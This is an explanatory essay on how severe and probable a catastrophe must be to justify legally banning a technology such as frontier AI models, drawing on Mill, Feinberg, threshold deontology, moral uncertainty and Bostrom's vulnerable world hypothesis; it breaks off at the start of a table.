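# How severe a catastrophe must be to justify restricting a powerful technology by force of law

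## What a threshold for coercion has to specify

Governments have long banned, recalled or halted technologies that could cause a catastrophe. They have ordered nuclear reactors to shut down and cut off funding for experiments on dangerous pathogens. In 2025 and 2026, legislators and officials turned their attention to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Most people accept that the state may restrict a technology when the danger is great enough. It is harder to say how great the danger must be, and the relevant moral theories, regulations and company policies usually give only a partial answer.

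Suppose a company is about to publish a new AI model that might help someone kill 40 people, or 4,000, or might do neither and instead help chemists find drugs. When may the state forbid the release?

### Harm to others

A legal ban is a form of coercion. *Coercive public health policies need context-specific ethical justifications* (Johnson, Ndlovu and colleagues, 2024) borrows a definition from the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which one party coerces another when it tries to keep the other from doing something by credibly threatening what it will do in response. A statute that fines companies for releasing a model fits this definition. A company's own promise to withhold the model does not, because the company can drop the promise without penalty. Most Western writing on the subject starts from a presumption in favour of liberty, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to coerce.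 Under that presumption, the state has to show that it may stop a release, and the company does not have to show that the release is wise.

The best-known account of what the state must show comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). His harm principle holds that society may use power over people against their will only "to prevent harm to others". Mill wrote that in many cases damage, or the probability of damage, doesn't justify interference, although readers often take the principle to permit it whenever harm is expected. The winner of a competitive examination, for example, harms the losers, but people generally accept that the law shouldn't intervene.

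Mill's discussion of poisons comes closest to the AI case. He thought the state would be right to ban the manufacture and sale of poison if people used it only for murder. But people also want poison for innocent and useful purposes, and a ban would stop them from buying it too. So he preferred lighter measures, such as a warning label and a register in which the seller records the buyer's name, the quantity and the stated purpose. He also distrusted prevention in general, because almost any freedom makes some crime easier, and officials can always cite that as a reason to restrict it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) cites the treaties against chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines as claims that some risks are intolerable however well anyone manages them. Those weapons are close to a poison used only for murder. A general-purpose AI model is more like real poison,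 because people also want it for innocent and useful purposes.

As *Ethics of selective restriction of liberty in a pandemic* points out, the harm principle does not settle how much restriction a given level of risk justifies. The American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg partly filled this gap in *Harm to Others* (1984). He required that the harm be substantial, that the law would probably prevent it, and that no equally effective means would be less burdensome. He argued that the graver a possible harm is, the less probable it has to be before the state may interfere. He also allowed useful activities to carry more risk than pointless ones. His account identifies what raises or lowers the threshold but does not specify a level.

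### Eight things to settle

A complete threshold has at least eight parts. The last column of this table gives invented answers as an example.

| Variable | What has to be settled | One possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | How much harm, in what unit, from one event or in total | 1,000 deaths from a single attack |
| Probability | How likely, over what period, compared with what baseline | One extra percentage point a year |
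| Imminence | How soon the harm would come, or when the last chance to prevent it passes | The last chance passes on the day of release |
| Reversibility | Whether anyone could repair the harm or withdraw the product | Nobody can recall published model weights |
| Standard of evidence | What proof the state needs | Two independent teams reach the same test result |
| Decision-maker | Who gives the order and who can overturn it | A regulator, with a court hearing within 30 days |
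| Strength | What the order forbids, and the penalty | No public release; internal research may go on |
| Duration | When the order lapses | After 90 days, unless the regulator proves its case again |

Imminence should be judged by how soon the last chance to prevent a harm will pass, which may be long before the harm occurs. Mill let an officer seize a man who is stepping onto an unsafe bridge when there is no time to warn him. The danger is to the man himself, so the case falls outside the harm principle, but it shows why timing matters: force is acceptable because the chance to use anything gentler is about to disappear. If a company plans to publish an AI model's weights (the numbers that make it up) for anyone to copy, the harm could be two years off and the last chance to prevent it could be tomorrow. The American standards agency NIST, in guidance that *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled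 Cyber Threats* (2026) quotes, suggests that risks may be intolerable when significant harms are imminent, when severe harms are already occurring, or when "catastrophic risks are present". Read literally, this requires a significant harm to be close but a catastrophic risk only to exist, so the last condition would cover a good deal of modern industry.

Reversibility is a separate consideration. The legal scholar Gregory Keating argues that it is reasonable to take greater precautions against severe and irreparable injuries than against mild ones that money can fully repair, and he complains that American negligence law reflects this difference poorly.

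What evidence counts and who decides are hard to settle separately, because the company that wants to sell a model usually has the best information about it. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue that setting a limit beforehand keeps a company from seeing its own risk estimate and then deciding that the figure is acceptable. They concede that the limit also gives the company a reason to produce a lower estimate. They think regulators have the most legitimacy to set the limit.

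A threshold has to specify the strength of the restriction, because a catastrophe severe enough to justify a three-month delay may not justify prison. According to *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, Feinberg held that criminal punishment differs from a tax in kind as well as in degree, because it carries condemnation. Each kind of restriction may therefore need its own threshold.

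### Multiplying harm by probability

The simplest way to put severity and probability on one scale is to multiply them. The state should restrict when

(*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *H* > *C*

where *p*₀ is the probability of the harm if the state does nothing, *p*₁ the probability with the restriction in force, *H* the size of the harm, and *C* everything the restriction costs, including benefits that people lose. Negligence law has a relative of this. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand wrote that liability depends on whether the burden of a precaution is less than the probability of the injury times its size.

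*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) estimates the expected annual harm from deliberate misuse of AI by multiplying the number of attempts per year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the harm per success, then subtracting the harm that would have happened without AI.

The formula cannot distinguish between two hypothetical models that add the same number of expected deaths in different ways. Model A gives small-time poisoners better advice, which raises the number of people they kill each year, in scattered cases, from 60 to 100. Model B is no use to poisoners, but each year one group tries to release a pathogen that would kill 4,000 people, and the model raises that group's chance of success from 0.1% to 1.1%. Each model therefore adds 40 expected deaths a year. If each death averted is valued at $10 million, a ban on either model would avert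 $400 million of harm a year. If the ban would cost the public $300 million a year, then under the formula the state should ban both. If a rival model already gives the same help and a ban would prevent only half the deaths, the harm averted falls to $200 million and the state should ban neither.

Many people would treat A and B differently, though they would disagree about which has the stronger case for restriction. A's deaths occur steadily and in public, so a government that guessed wrong can change course the next year. B gives a government nothing to learn from in most years, and then kills 4,000 people at once, perhaps more casualties than a city's hospitals can handle. That favours acting earlier against B. However, a ban on A almost certainly saves 40 people a year, while in 99 years out of 100 a ban on B saves no one and only deprives people of the model. The estimate for A is also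 easier to verify, because a regulator could check it against coroners' records. The 1% annual probability for B is a judgement. If the true probability is 0.1%, the expected toll is 4 deaths a year, and if it is 5%, the expected toll is 200.

Anyone who wants to treat B more strictly has to add something to the multiplication, such as extra weight on large losses or a lower standard of proof for irreversible ones. This seems defensible, but a law that relies on this choice ought to state it.

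The formula also works poorly at the far end of Feinberg's scale. A model with a one in 200 million chance of killing all eight billion people alive again has an expected toll of 40 deaths, but few governments would ban anything on such odds. Some risk rules therefore include a floor, a probability so low that the regulator ignores the outcome. A floor is open to abuse, though, because a hundred products can each fall just below it even when their combined probability of causing the outcome is well above it.

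The legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for situations where nobody can assign a probability. Under this principle, which *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies to AI, the state may regulate without conclusive evidence that the worst case will happen, given how bad it would be. But the argument for regulating then rests entirely on severity, and a worst case is easy to imagine. Whether the principle applies to AI depends on whether the probabilities are missing or just unreliable. People who would call a one-in-a-hundred estimate worthless often still have a view on whether one in two is too high, which suggests they have at least a rough probability in mind.

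### Heaps and near-catastrophes

One grain of sand is not a heap, and adding a single grain never turns something that is not a heap into one. Repeating that step leads to the conclusion that a million grains are not a heap either. Philosophers call this the sorites paradox, or paradox of the heap, and take it as the mark of a vague word, which has clear cases, clear non-cases and a range between them with no visible boundary.

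Moral words are vague in the same way. Constantinescu's *Moral Vagueness* gives the example of a blood test. If it is wrong to draw 5,000 millilitres of blood from a person for a test, it is wrong to draw 4,999, and repeating that step leads to the conclusion that it is wrong to draw even one. Dougherty's *Vague Value* (2013) gives the example of saving a friend at the expense of strangers. You may do this if the strangers are few but not if there are very many, and thirteen looks like a borderline case. Threshold deontology, the view that rights give way once enough is at stake, has the same problem. Some philosophers think an exact number exists but nobody can know it, and others think our words never fixed one, so neither view gives a legislator a number to use.

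The law can draw a line anyway, as it does with an age limit of 18. Constantinescu comments that nobody seriously thinks this limit removes the vagueness, since what harms a boy one second before he turns 18 also harms him one second after. Legal thresholds for catastrophic AI risk leave the same vagueness. Anterola and colleagues note that California and New York define such risk by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, but the 51st victim has no special moral standing. Some cut-offs are still wrong. Four thousand deaths from one attack is a catastrophe on any ordinary use of the word, and a cut-off of four million would exclude it.

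"Near-catastrophe" is ambiguous as well as vague. It can mean an outcome almost as bad as a catastrophe, such as a poisoning that kills 45 people if the threshold is more than 50 deaths. It can also mean an event that almost became a catastrophe. In September 1983, for example, a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the alarm was false, and nobody died.

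A law that allowed a shutdown after a "near-catastrophe" would work quite differently on the two readings. If the term covers events like the poisoning, officials can count the deaths, but they act only after 45 people have died. If it covers false alarms, they can act before anyone is hurt, but they have to establish how close the event came to catastrophe, which depends on what would have happened if one man had decided otherwise. Even so, Koessler and colleagues list near misses among the data that could help show which abilities in a model would make the risk unacceptable.

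### A number or a judgement

A legislature that has picked its variables can write them down as a rule, with fixed figures, or as a standard, such as a ban on releases that pose an "unreasonable risk". In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) describes a rule as law whose content is set before anyone acts, while a judge or official gives a standard its content afterwards, when applying it. Rules tend to take more work to write, but standards tend to take more work to use, because each person has to predict how the words will be interpreted. People are more likely to comply with a law when they can easily find out what it requires.

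Drafting a rule is most worthwhile when it will govern thousands of similar acts, as a speed limit does. Companies release only a handful of frontier models a year, each unlike the last, so this reasoning favours a standard. But a court that decides after 4,000 deaths that a release was unreasonable can do little more than award damages. To prevent irreversible harm, someone has to apply the standard before the release, and the company's freedom to release the model then depends on how one official interprets "unreasonable".

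In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommend that frontier AI regulation begin mostly with broad principles under close supervision and become more rule-like over time. They argue that specific rules are easier to enforce and give developers certainty, but go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. Their advice depends on stated assumptions, including that the risks are poorly understood and that frontier developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty. It also concerns safety duties, and a company that misjudges what such a duty requires can usually fix the fault. Mistakes about a ban are harder to correct, and Mill's worry about preventive powers applies more strongly to bans, so the case for some fixed figures is stronger for a ban than for the duties they discuss.

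### What the number measures

Even a precise figure can mislead if it measures the wrong thing. Three kinds of threshold appear in AI policy.

A harm threshold is a level of damage, such as a number of deaths. Koessler and colleagues use the term "risk threshold" for a level of damage combined with a likelihood. Older industries have risk thresholds. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. AI companies have mostly left out the likelihood. OpenAI's framework refers to the death or injury of thousands of people, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that the framework attaches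 no probability to any specific risk.

A capability threshold is a level of ability in the model, such as being able to give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon. Testers can measure ability far more easily than they can estimate how many deaths the model might cause. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) stresses that ability is only a stand-in for danger. The same ability is more dangerous when many people want to misuse it or when society has poor defences.

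A scope threshold determines who has to comply. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. This figure is easy to check, but Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination. One reason for caution, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is that better data and model design can raise a model's abilities without more computation. The threshold can therefore miss dangerous models and catch harmless ones, so a state that banned every model above it would not have shown that those models threaten harm to others.

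Justifying a ban with a capability test requires estimating how many expected deaths a given score implies. Anterola and colleagues tried to do this. For cyberattacks, they built an illustrative model and guessed most of its inputs. For biological weapons, they found the public evidence too thin to support any figure.

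## Threshold deontology and the number of lives that outweigh a right

Multiplying harm by probability treats the violation of a right as one more harm to weigh. Many moral philosophers think this is a mistake. Their standard example is a surgeon with five patients dying of organ failure and one healthy patient whose organs would save them. If the decision has no other effects, killing the healthy patient has the better result, and a consequentialist, who judges acts only by their results, seems bound to approve, though almost nobody else does. Deontologists hold that some acts, such as killing an innocent person, are wrong even when they lead to a better outcome.

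Absolutism, the opposite position, also faces an objection. Suppose a hidden nuclear device will kill a million people unless the authorities torture an innocent person. An absolutist has to let the million die, because absolutism prohibits torturing the innocent whatever the consequences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Deontological Ethics*, many philosophers would regard that as enough to refute the theory. An absolutist could reply with John Taurek's argument that two deaths are not twice as bad as one, because nobody suffers both. But that argument implies that there is no reason to save five people rather than one even when doing so violates no right, and most deontologists do not accept that.

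Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), one of the strongest defenses of individual rights, treats rights as side constraints, meaning limits on what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal. In a footnote, Nozick asked whether these constraints are absolute or may give way to avert "catastrophic moral horror", but wrote that he hoped largely to avoid the question. He gave no number and no test for what counts as a horror. Threshold deontologists answer that rights do give way once the harm of respecting them is great enough.

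### Moore's dam

The American legal philosopher Michael Moore gave this answer its best-known form in *Torture and the Balance of Evils* (1989). He was writing about Israel's Landau Commission, which had examined how the General Security Service interrogated terrorist suspects and had largely defended the service's past methods. According to Alexander's summary in *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000), Moore holds that nobody may torture or kill an innocent person to save two or three others, but that the act becomes permissible, and perhaps obligatory, when enough people are at risk.

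Moore illustrated this with an image he credited to the philosopher Joseph Raz. Water rising behind a dam makes no difference to the valley below until it passes the top and spills over. Threatened deaths likewise accumulate without changing what anyone may do until they exceed the threshold. Cook (2017), in *Three Worries about Moderate Deontology*, quotes Moore as setting the threshold very high. Moore thought that almost all the decisions a real interrogator faces, and perhaps all of them, would fall short of it. Thomas Nagel, writing about killing, suggested a threshold of fifty innocent deaths, though only as an illustration.

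The image doesn't settle how to reason once the threshold is passed. If the constraint disappears, interrogators may torture a second and a third innocent person whenever that saves a few more lives. If it persists, each further wrong needs its own justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, which Moore wrote with his critic Larry Alexander, lists this among the theory's open difficulties.

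### A threshold of 1,000 lives

Suppose that torturing one innocent person is permissible if it would save at least 1,000 lives, and wrong otherwise. (Alexander's own cases use 100, but the size of the number makes no difference to his argument.)

A threshold deontologist who permits torture to save 1,000 lives must explain why the threshold is not 900 or 2,000. At that threshold, the police may torture to save 1,000 hostages but must let 999 die. The two cases differ by one life, and everyone in this debate agrees that one life cannot justify torture. A legislature can choose a number for convenience, but a threshold deontologist is supposed to be describing when torture is actually wrong.

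Alexander then considers a case just below a threshold of 1,000 lives. A terrorist has hidden 999 hostages near a bomb. The police are holding his mother, who had no part in the plot, and they believe that he would reveal the location if they tortured her. They may not torture her, because the number of lives at stake is one below the threshold. But they know roughly where the bomb is, and a man in a wheelchair is close enough that the blast might injure him but would not kill him. The police trick him into moving closer, so that he cannot get away in time. Now 1,000 people will die if the police do nothing, so they may torture the mother. The terrorist talks and everyone survives. Even the man in the wheelchair has arguably gained, since the bomb no longer threatens to injure him. The police have made a forbidden act permissible by putting one more person in mortal danger.

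In another of Alexander's cases, the terrorist has hidden 1,000 hostages in many places, each with its own bomb. The police begin to torture his mother, and he tells them where one hostage is. Only 999 are still at risk, which is below the threshold of 1,000, so the police apparently have to stop. They have tortured a woman to save one person, and the other 999 hostages counted only toward reaching the threshold. In a further case, the police torture the terrorist's innocent brother and sister together because they doubt that torturing one would be enough. A thousand lives justify one torture but not two, so the police have violated somebody's rights, but it is hard to say whose.

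Cook defends thresholds against each of these cases. In the case of the scattered hostages, he argues that the police should judge the torture as a single course of action that will save all 1,000 people, and so should not stop after the first. This is sensible, but Cook accepts that if the terrorist falls silent halfway through, the torture was never permissible. The police cannot know in advance whether he will, so Cook's answer gives them no guidance without an account of how to act under uncertainty.

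Cook replies that luring the man in the wheelchair is itself a wrong, because the police use him as a means of making the torture permissible. The 1,000 lives only just justify the torture, so they cannot justify the luring as well. With a million lives at stake, Cook would allow both. This reply does not cover a case in which the man wheels himself towards the bomb unprompted. If a police officer shouts a warning, 999 people die, but if the officer keeps quiet, everyone is saved. Deontologists usually judge a failure to act more leniently than an act, so they will find it harder to condemn the silence than the luring.

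Cook's answer about the brother and sister seems the weakest of the three. He suggests that the police have broken an impersonal moral constraint one time too many, without violating the right of either sibling in particular. But one attraction of deontology is that it explains why the victim of a wrong has a complaint that nobody else has. On Cook's account, neither sibling seems to have that complaint.

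### Whether a vague boundary helps

Anthony Ellis argued in *Deontology and the Arbitrary*, a version of a paper he published in 1992, that a vague threshold is no less arbitrary than an exact one. He imagines that terrorists will blow up a plane unless someone commits a murder. Act 1 is murdering one person to save one, Act 2 is murdering one to save two, and so on up to Act 400. Most deontologists think that Act 1 is wrong and Act 400 is permissible. Ellis grants that the change between them may be gradual, like the change from red to orange on a spectrum, so that no act is the last wrong one. But people who had to divide red from orange would know roughly where to put the line, and they would not know even roughly where to put it for the murders. Saying that the change happens somewhere between Act 50 and Act 60 is therefore as arbitrary as saying that it happens at Act 57, and a range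 from Act 7 to Act 20 would be no worse.

Ellis traces the problem to the lack of a common measure. Deontologists hold that murder is wrong in itself, whereas the deaths on the plane matter because they are bad results. He contrasts this with a driver who breaks the speed limit on an empty road to get a heart attack patient to hospital. People may disagree about how fast the driver should go, but the speed limit and the driver's reason for breaking it have the same purpose, which is to protect life and limb.

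Moore replied in *Placing Blame* (1997) that the worry about arbitrary thresholds is just the old puzzle about heaps. People who cannot say how many stones make a heap still know that heaps exist. Likewise, they can know that torturing one person is justified to save a whole city but not to save two people, even if they cannot say where the threshold lies. Moore is right that a blurred line can divide things that really differ, but this only partly answers Ellis. People learn the word "heap" from examples and mostly agree on the clear cases, whereas even philosophers who accept thresholds don't agree like this about when a right can be overridden. For example, an act that would save fifty people might pass Nagel's test, while Moore doubted that any real interrogation would pass his.

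In *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018), Moore responds to Alexander's related charge that thresholds are foreign to deontology and that its defenders add them only to escape embarrassing examples. Moore answers that a single principle, that the most stringent obligation prevails, applies throughout. The duty not to torture is more stringent when few lives are at stake, but the duty to prevent deaths becomes more stringent when very many are. The threshold is the region where the order of the two duties changes, which can exist even if nobody can say exactly where it begins.

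This seems a good answer to the charge that thresholds are an afterthought. It depends, as Moore recognises, on measuring a duty's stringency without assuming the conclusion. If we can measure the stringency of the duty not to torture only by the number of lives that override it, the explanation is circular. Punishment might offer an independent measure, since people think that graver wrongs deserve heavier sentences. But sentences only rank wrongs against each other, and don't show how many lives must be saved to justify a given wrong.

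Schoenfield (2016), in *Moral Vagueness Is Ontic Vagueness*, argues that some moral questions may have no sharp answer. The usual accounts trace vagueness to our words or to our ignorance. She thinks neither works for a moral realist, someone who believes that moral facts hold whatever people think or say. She imagines a couple agonising over whether an abortion at 150 days would be permissible. A linguistic anthropologist gives them survey data on how their community uses the word "permissible", and they conclude from it that the abortion is permissible. This would be an absurd way to settle their question, though a reasonable way to settle whether a man with thinning hair counts as bald. Schoenfield concludes that if moral realism is true and morality is vague, the vagueness lies in morality itself and would remain even for someone who knew everything and spoke a perfect language.

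One of her examples is close to Moore's. It is wrong to amputate a person's arm to save one life, but permissible to do so to save a billion. If morality itself is vague about the cases in between, there may be no first number at which the amputation becomes permissible, and Alexander cannot insist on one. His wheelchair case is also somewhat weaker, because one extra person no longer makes a clearly wrong act by the police clearly permissible, although the police could still lure a crowd.

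Schoenfield's conclusion is conditional, and she offers no positive defence of the idea that the world itself can be vague, which many philosophers reject. Nozick, by contrast, had pictured a sudden jump rather than a smooth transition, as he explained in a later remark that Ellis quotes. Even a reader who accepts Schoenfield's whole argument still has to answer Ellis's question of why morality would be vague between 500 and 5,000 lives but not between 5 and 50.

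Cook replaces the single threshold with a range and proposes to locate it by asking people. Below the range torture is wrong, within it the police may torture or refrain, and above it they must torture. To find the two ends, researchers would put many hypothetical cases to people and average their considered judgements within each culture. Ellis had already rejected this method. If everybody agreed on fifty lives and nobody could give a reason, he thought, the agreement would be a bizarre mystery and would settle nothing, because people must be able to judge the morality of their own group. Cook replies that the thresholds can move as people reflect and argue.

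Ellis has the stronger argument if the question is what morality requires. A survey might find that most respondents think 499 lives are too few, but that would not make the torture wrong. This reasoning does not apply when a community is choosing a rule to live under, and Ellis himself proposes that people think about moral requirements as they think about legislation. A law's aim shows lawmakers roughly where a cut-off should fall, and they can then choose an arbitrary point within that range without pretending to have discovered the exact number.

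### Thresholds that rise with the wrong

A fixed threshold of 1,000 lives would be absurd for minor wrongs, since it would forbid telling a lie to save 999 people. Many threshold deontologists therefore use a sliding scale, on which more must be at stake to justify a graver wrong. Samantha Brennan, for instance, thinks far less must be at stake to justify punching someone in the nose than to justify killing them.

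The arithmetic of a sliding scale is simple. Let *w* stand for the gravity of the wrong, with torture at 1, and let *k* be the number of lives that would justify torture, here 1,000. An act that saves *n* lives is permissible when

*n* ≥ *k* × *w*

If a punch is one five-hundredth as grave as torture, saving two lives is enough to justify it. But the condition can also be written as *n* − *kw* ≥ 0, which is what a consequentialist would calculate if they counted the wrong itself as a bad result and weighted it heavily. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, citing Amartya Sen, likewise says that the sliding scale may approve exactly the same acts as a form of consequentialism that gives extra weight to what the agent does personally.

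Even if the two theories approve the same acts, Cook thinks they differ over what is owed afterwards. In his view, violating a constraint remains wrong in one respect even when it is the right thing to do overall, so someone who tortures one innocent person to save a city owes that person an apology or amends. A consequentialist who has chosen the best available act has less reason to think they owe anything. This difference may not matter to someone who only wants to know what to do. The sliding scale leaves Ellis's problem unsolved, because the formula doesn't fix *k*. However, fixing *k* for one wrong would fix it for the rest, provided that people can agree on how the wrongs compare in gravity.

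### When the catastrophe is only probable

In Alexander's cases, the hostages will certainly die if the police do nothing. Usually nobody can be sure, and a threshold of 1,000 lives could then mean at least two things. It could require 1,000 expected deaths, or it could require the person acting to have a high enough credence, or degree of belief, that 1,000 people will die. The table below uses invented dangers, counts a credence of at least 50% as high enough, and assumes that violating the right would certainly avert the danger.

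| Danger | Expected deaths | At least 1,000 expected deaths? | Credence of at least 50% in 1,000 deaths? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% chance of 100,000 deaths | 2,000 | Yes | No |
| 60% chance of 1,200 deaths | 720 | No | Yes |
| 1 in 4 million chance of 8 billion deaths | 2,000 | Yes | No |

The last row raises the problem of tiny probabilities again, since few people would torture someone to remove a risk of one in four million. Nagel thought that absolute restrictions should hold unless the considerations against them are "overpoweringly weighty and extremely certain". That standard would rule out the 2% case as well.

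Relying on credence alone is no better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* discusses Frank Jackson's example of a doctor who can treat a skin complaint with any of three drugs. Drug A will relieve it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but the doctor cannot tell which is which. The doctor should obviously prescribe drug A, even though it is certain not to be the best of the three. The right choice on the evidence therefore depends on how bad the possible mistakes are as well as how likely they are. A 40% chance of a million deaths fails the 50% test in the table, yet it is a much stronger reason to act than a 60% chance of 1,200. A sensible rule would probably combine a number of expected deaths with a minimum credence, and both numbers would have to be justified.

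A person can also be unsure whether an act would violate a right. Jackson and Smith's best-known example, in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), involves a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot him. Suppose it is permissible to kill a deliberate attacker but absolutely wrong to kill someone endangering others by accident. Nobody knows whether the skier is acting deliberately. A natural suggestion is that shooting him is permissible if the probability that he is innocent is low enough, say below 5%.

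Suppose a second skier on another slope threatens ten other people. Each skier has a 4% chance of being innocent, and the two chances are independent. Each shot passes the test on its own, so by that test it is right to shoot the first skier and right to shoot the second. But the probability that at least one of them is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or 7.84%, so shooting both fails the test and is wrong.

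One way to avoid the contradiction is to consider each skier's complaint separately. The prohibition on killing the innocent protects individuals, so each skier can object only to the 4% chance that he himself is innocent. Neither can object to the 7.84% chance that at least one of them is innocent, so both shots are permissible. This reasoning seems natural for two skiers, but with a thousand, each 4% likely to be innocent, it would approve a policy that kills about 40 innocent people. That may not refute it. Criminal courts that demanded certainty would never convict anyone, and most people accept courts that are virtually certain to punish some innocent people over the years, provided that the evidence against each defendant is strong.

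Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, reaches a similar result in a different way. He proposes that deontologists judge each choice separately and give no independent verdict on combinations. Jackson and Smith had anticipated a proposal like this and imagined a case in which the shooter could hit both skiers with one bullet. Tarsney replies that the shooter still faces two choices, as long as he could have shot either skier alone. If he can only shoot both or neither, he faces one choice, with a 7.84% risk, and shooting is wrong. Shooting both is therefore permissible only when he could also have shot them one at a time, which Tarsney admits is extremely counterintuitive.

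He also presents a chain of cases as a challenge to absolutists. Suppose that someone may take a 1% risk of killing an innocent person to save ten people for certain. Then a thousand people in different places may each do the same, although the probability that at least one innocent person dies is about 99.996%. If so, one person may take the thousand risks over a lifetime, or all at once, or by pressing one button, or even when the risks can only be taken together, so that there is a single choice to make. Now suppose that the risks are linked, so that pressing the button is certain to kill exactly ten innocent people, and then that the person pressing it knows their names. No step seems important enough to make a permissible act wrong. Yet in the last case someone knowingly kills ten innocent people to save 10,000, which an absolutist has to forbid.

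A threshold deontologist can accept that ending, because in every case in the chain the act saves 1,000 people for each innocent person it can be expected to kill. Someone who set the threshold at 1,000 expected lives saved per expected innocent death would approve every case. The same method gives consistent answers about the skiers. Shooting one saves ten people at a 4% risk of killing an innocent, which is 250 lives per expected innocent death, and shooting both gives the same ratio. Counting expected lives is therefore the tidiest way to deal with small risks that are acceptable individually but not in combination. Tarsney objects that it gives up most of what was distinctive about deontology, because it treats a right as a very large number in a sum.

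Tarsney would prefer to keep a threshold of credence, though he knows that it raises Alexander's question again. Why should a 27% chance of breaking a promise be acceptable and a 28% chance forbidden? He argues for a threshold of 50%, at least in simple cases. Suppose you have tickets to a big game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house this afternoon. Keeping a promise matters more than any amount of fun, and breaking one is worse than any dull afternoon. When the probability that you promised is 50% or more, painting gives you at least as good a chance as the game of reaching any given level of value, and a better chance of reaching some levels. Below 50%, this is no longer true.

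This at least derives a number from something other than intuition. But the number is much too lax for serious wrongs, since a judge shouldn't sentence a defendant who has a 49% chance of being innocent. Tarsney agrees that this implication looks implausible, and he allows deontologists to add stricter requirements on other grounds.

### From torture to a ban on a product

Philosophers use torture and killing in these examples because few wrongs are graver. Banning a product is much milder coercion, and it usually falls on someone who is a source of the danger. The terrorist's mother threatens nobody, and the police use her suffering as a tool. A government that bans a dangerous heater does not use the manufacturer this way, since the public would be just as safe if the manufacturer had never existed. The manufacturer is more like the skier, who may be innocent but still endangers others.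 If a product clearly puts other people in serious danger, its maker probably has no right to sell it, and Mill's harm principle can justify the ban even when few lives are at stake. A threshold matters more when the product may well be harmless, or when the ban also stops people from using it safely.

Even then, the number of lives that would justify torture is a poor guide to the number that would justify a ban. On a sliding scale, if saving 1,000 lives would justify torture, preventing a single death, or even a small chance of one, might justify taking a heater off the market. Punishment has to be considered separately from the ban itself. *No, Capital Punishment Is Not Morally Required* answers Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule's argument that the state may be obliged to execute murderers if executions deter enough murders. It holds that an execution is not equivalent to the murders the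 state fails to deter, because it is a purposeful killing and an unjustified punishment. It adds that accepting a catastrophic threshold does not commit anyone to capital punishment. Prison is a lesser penalty, but it is also a punishment, and a seller does not become more blameworthy because a ban would prevent more deaths.

A ban also spreads its burdens over many people, which torture does not. Brennan holds that some losses are too trivial to count towards overriding a right, so no number of minor headaches could justify a murder. If the same rule applied to the burdens of a ban, inconvenience to ten million customers would not count against preventing one death, and the state could ban almost anything, including cars. Cook thinks small harms always count for something, which fits product bans better. Some bans also cause deaths, which must be weighed against the deaths they prevent.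 A government that withdraws a medicine to protect some patients may let others die. Cook's point about amends applies more easily to a ban than to torture, because a government can compensate a manufacturer whose product later turns out to be safe.

Alexander's worry about the margin applies almost unchanged to bans. If the law allows a ban at 1,000 expected deaths, an official who wants one can count two hazards of 600 as one, and a manufacturer can count one hazard of 1,800 as three. The skier problem also applies, because governments judge many products over the years. Suppose 200 products each have an independent 0.5% chance of killing 1,000 people. Each accounts for only five expected deaths, but together they account for 1,000, and the chance that at least one of them kills 1,000 people is about 63%. A regulator who judged each product separately, as Tarsney would have individuals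 judge their choices, would approve all 200, while one who looked at the total might ban them all, even though each was 99.5% likely to be harmless.

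## Nick Bostrom's definition of civilizational devastation

Threshold deontologists rarely give a number. The philosopher Nick Bostrom did in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), although he was considering coercion on a far larger scale than a ban on one product. He was looking for a level of destruction bad enough that people might reasonably accept constant surveillance of everyone on Earth, or an institution able to overrule any government, if nothing else would prevent it.

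### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck rather than careful policy, and it cannot un-invent a technology once it has drawn it.

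Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom imagines that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough. In what he calls the optimistic scenario, the American government learns of this early and bans nuclear physics outside a few secure facilities. The government could not publish its reasons without spreading the secret, so it would struggle to defend the ban in court. Physicists who had lost their jobs would wonder what was so dangerous, and some of them would work it out. After a few cities had been destroyed, the state might confiscate glass and batteries and execute people on the spot for possessing them.

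Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world has sufficiently left what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone wants forbidden. The world also has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states when their vital interests are at stake. Finally, people's motives vary widely. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

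Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He distinguishes four ways it could be true.

| Type | How devastation comes about | Example | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
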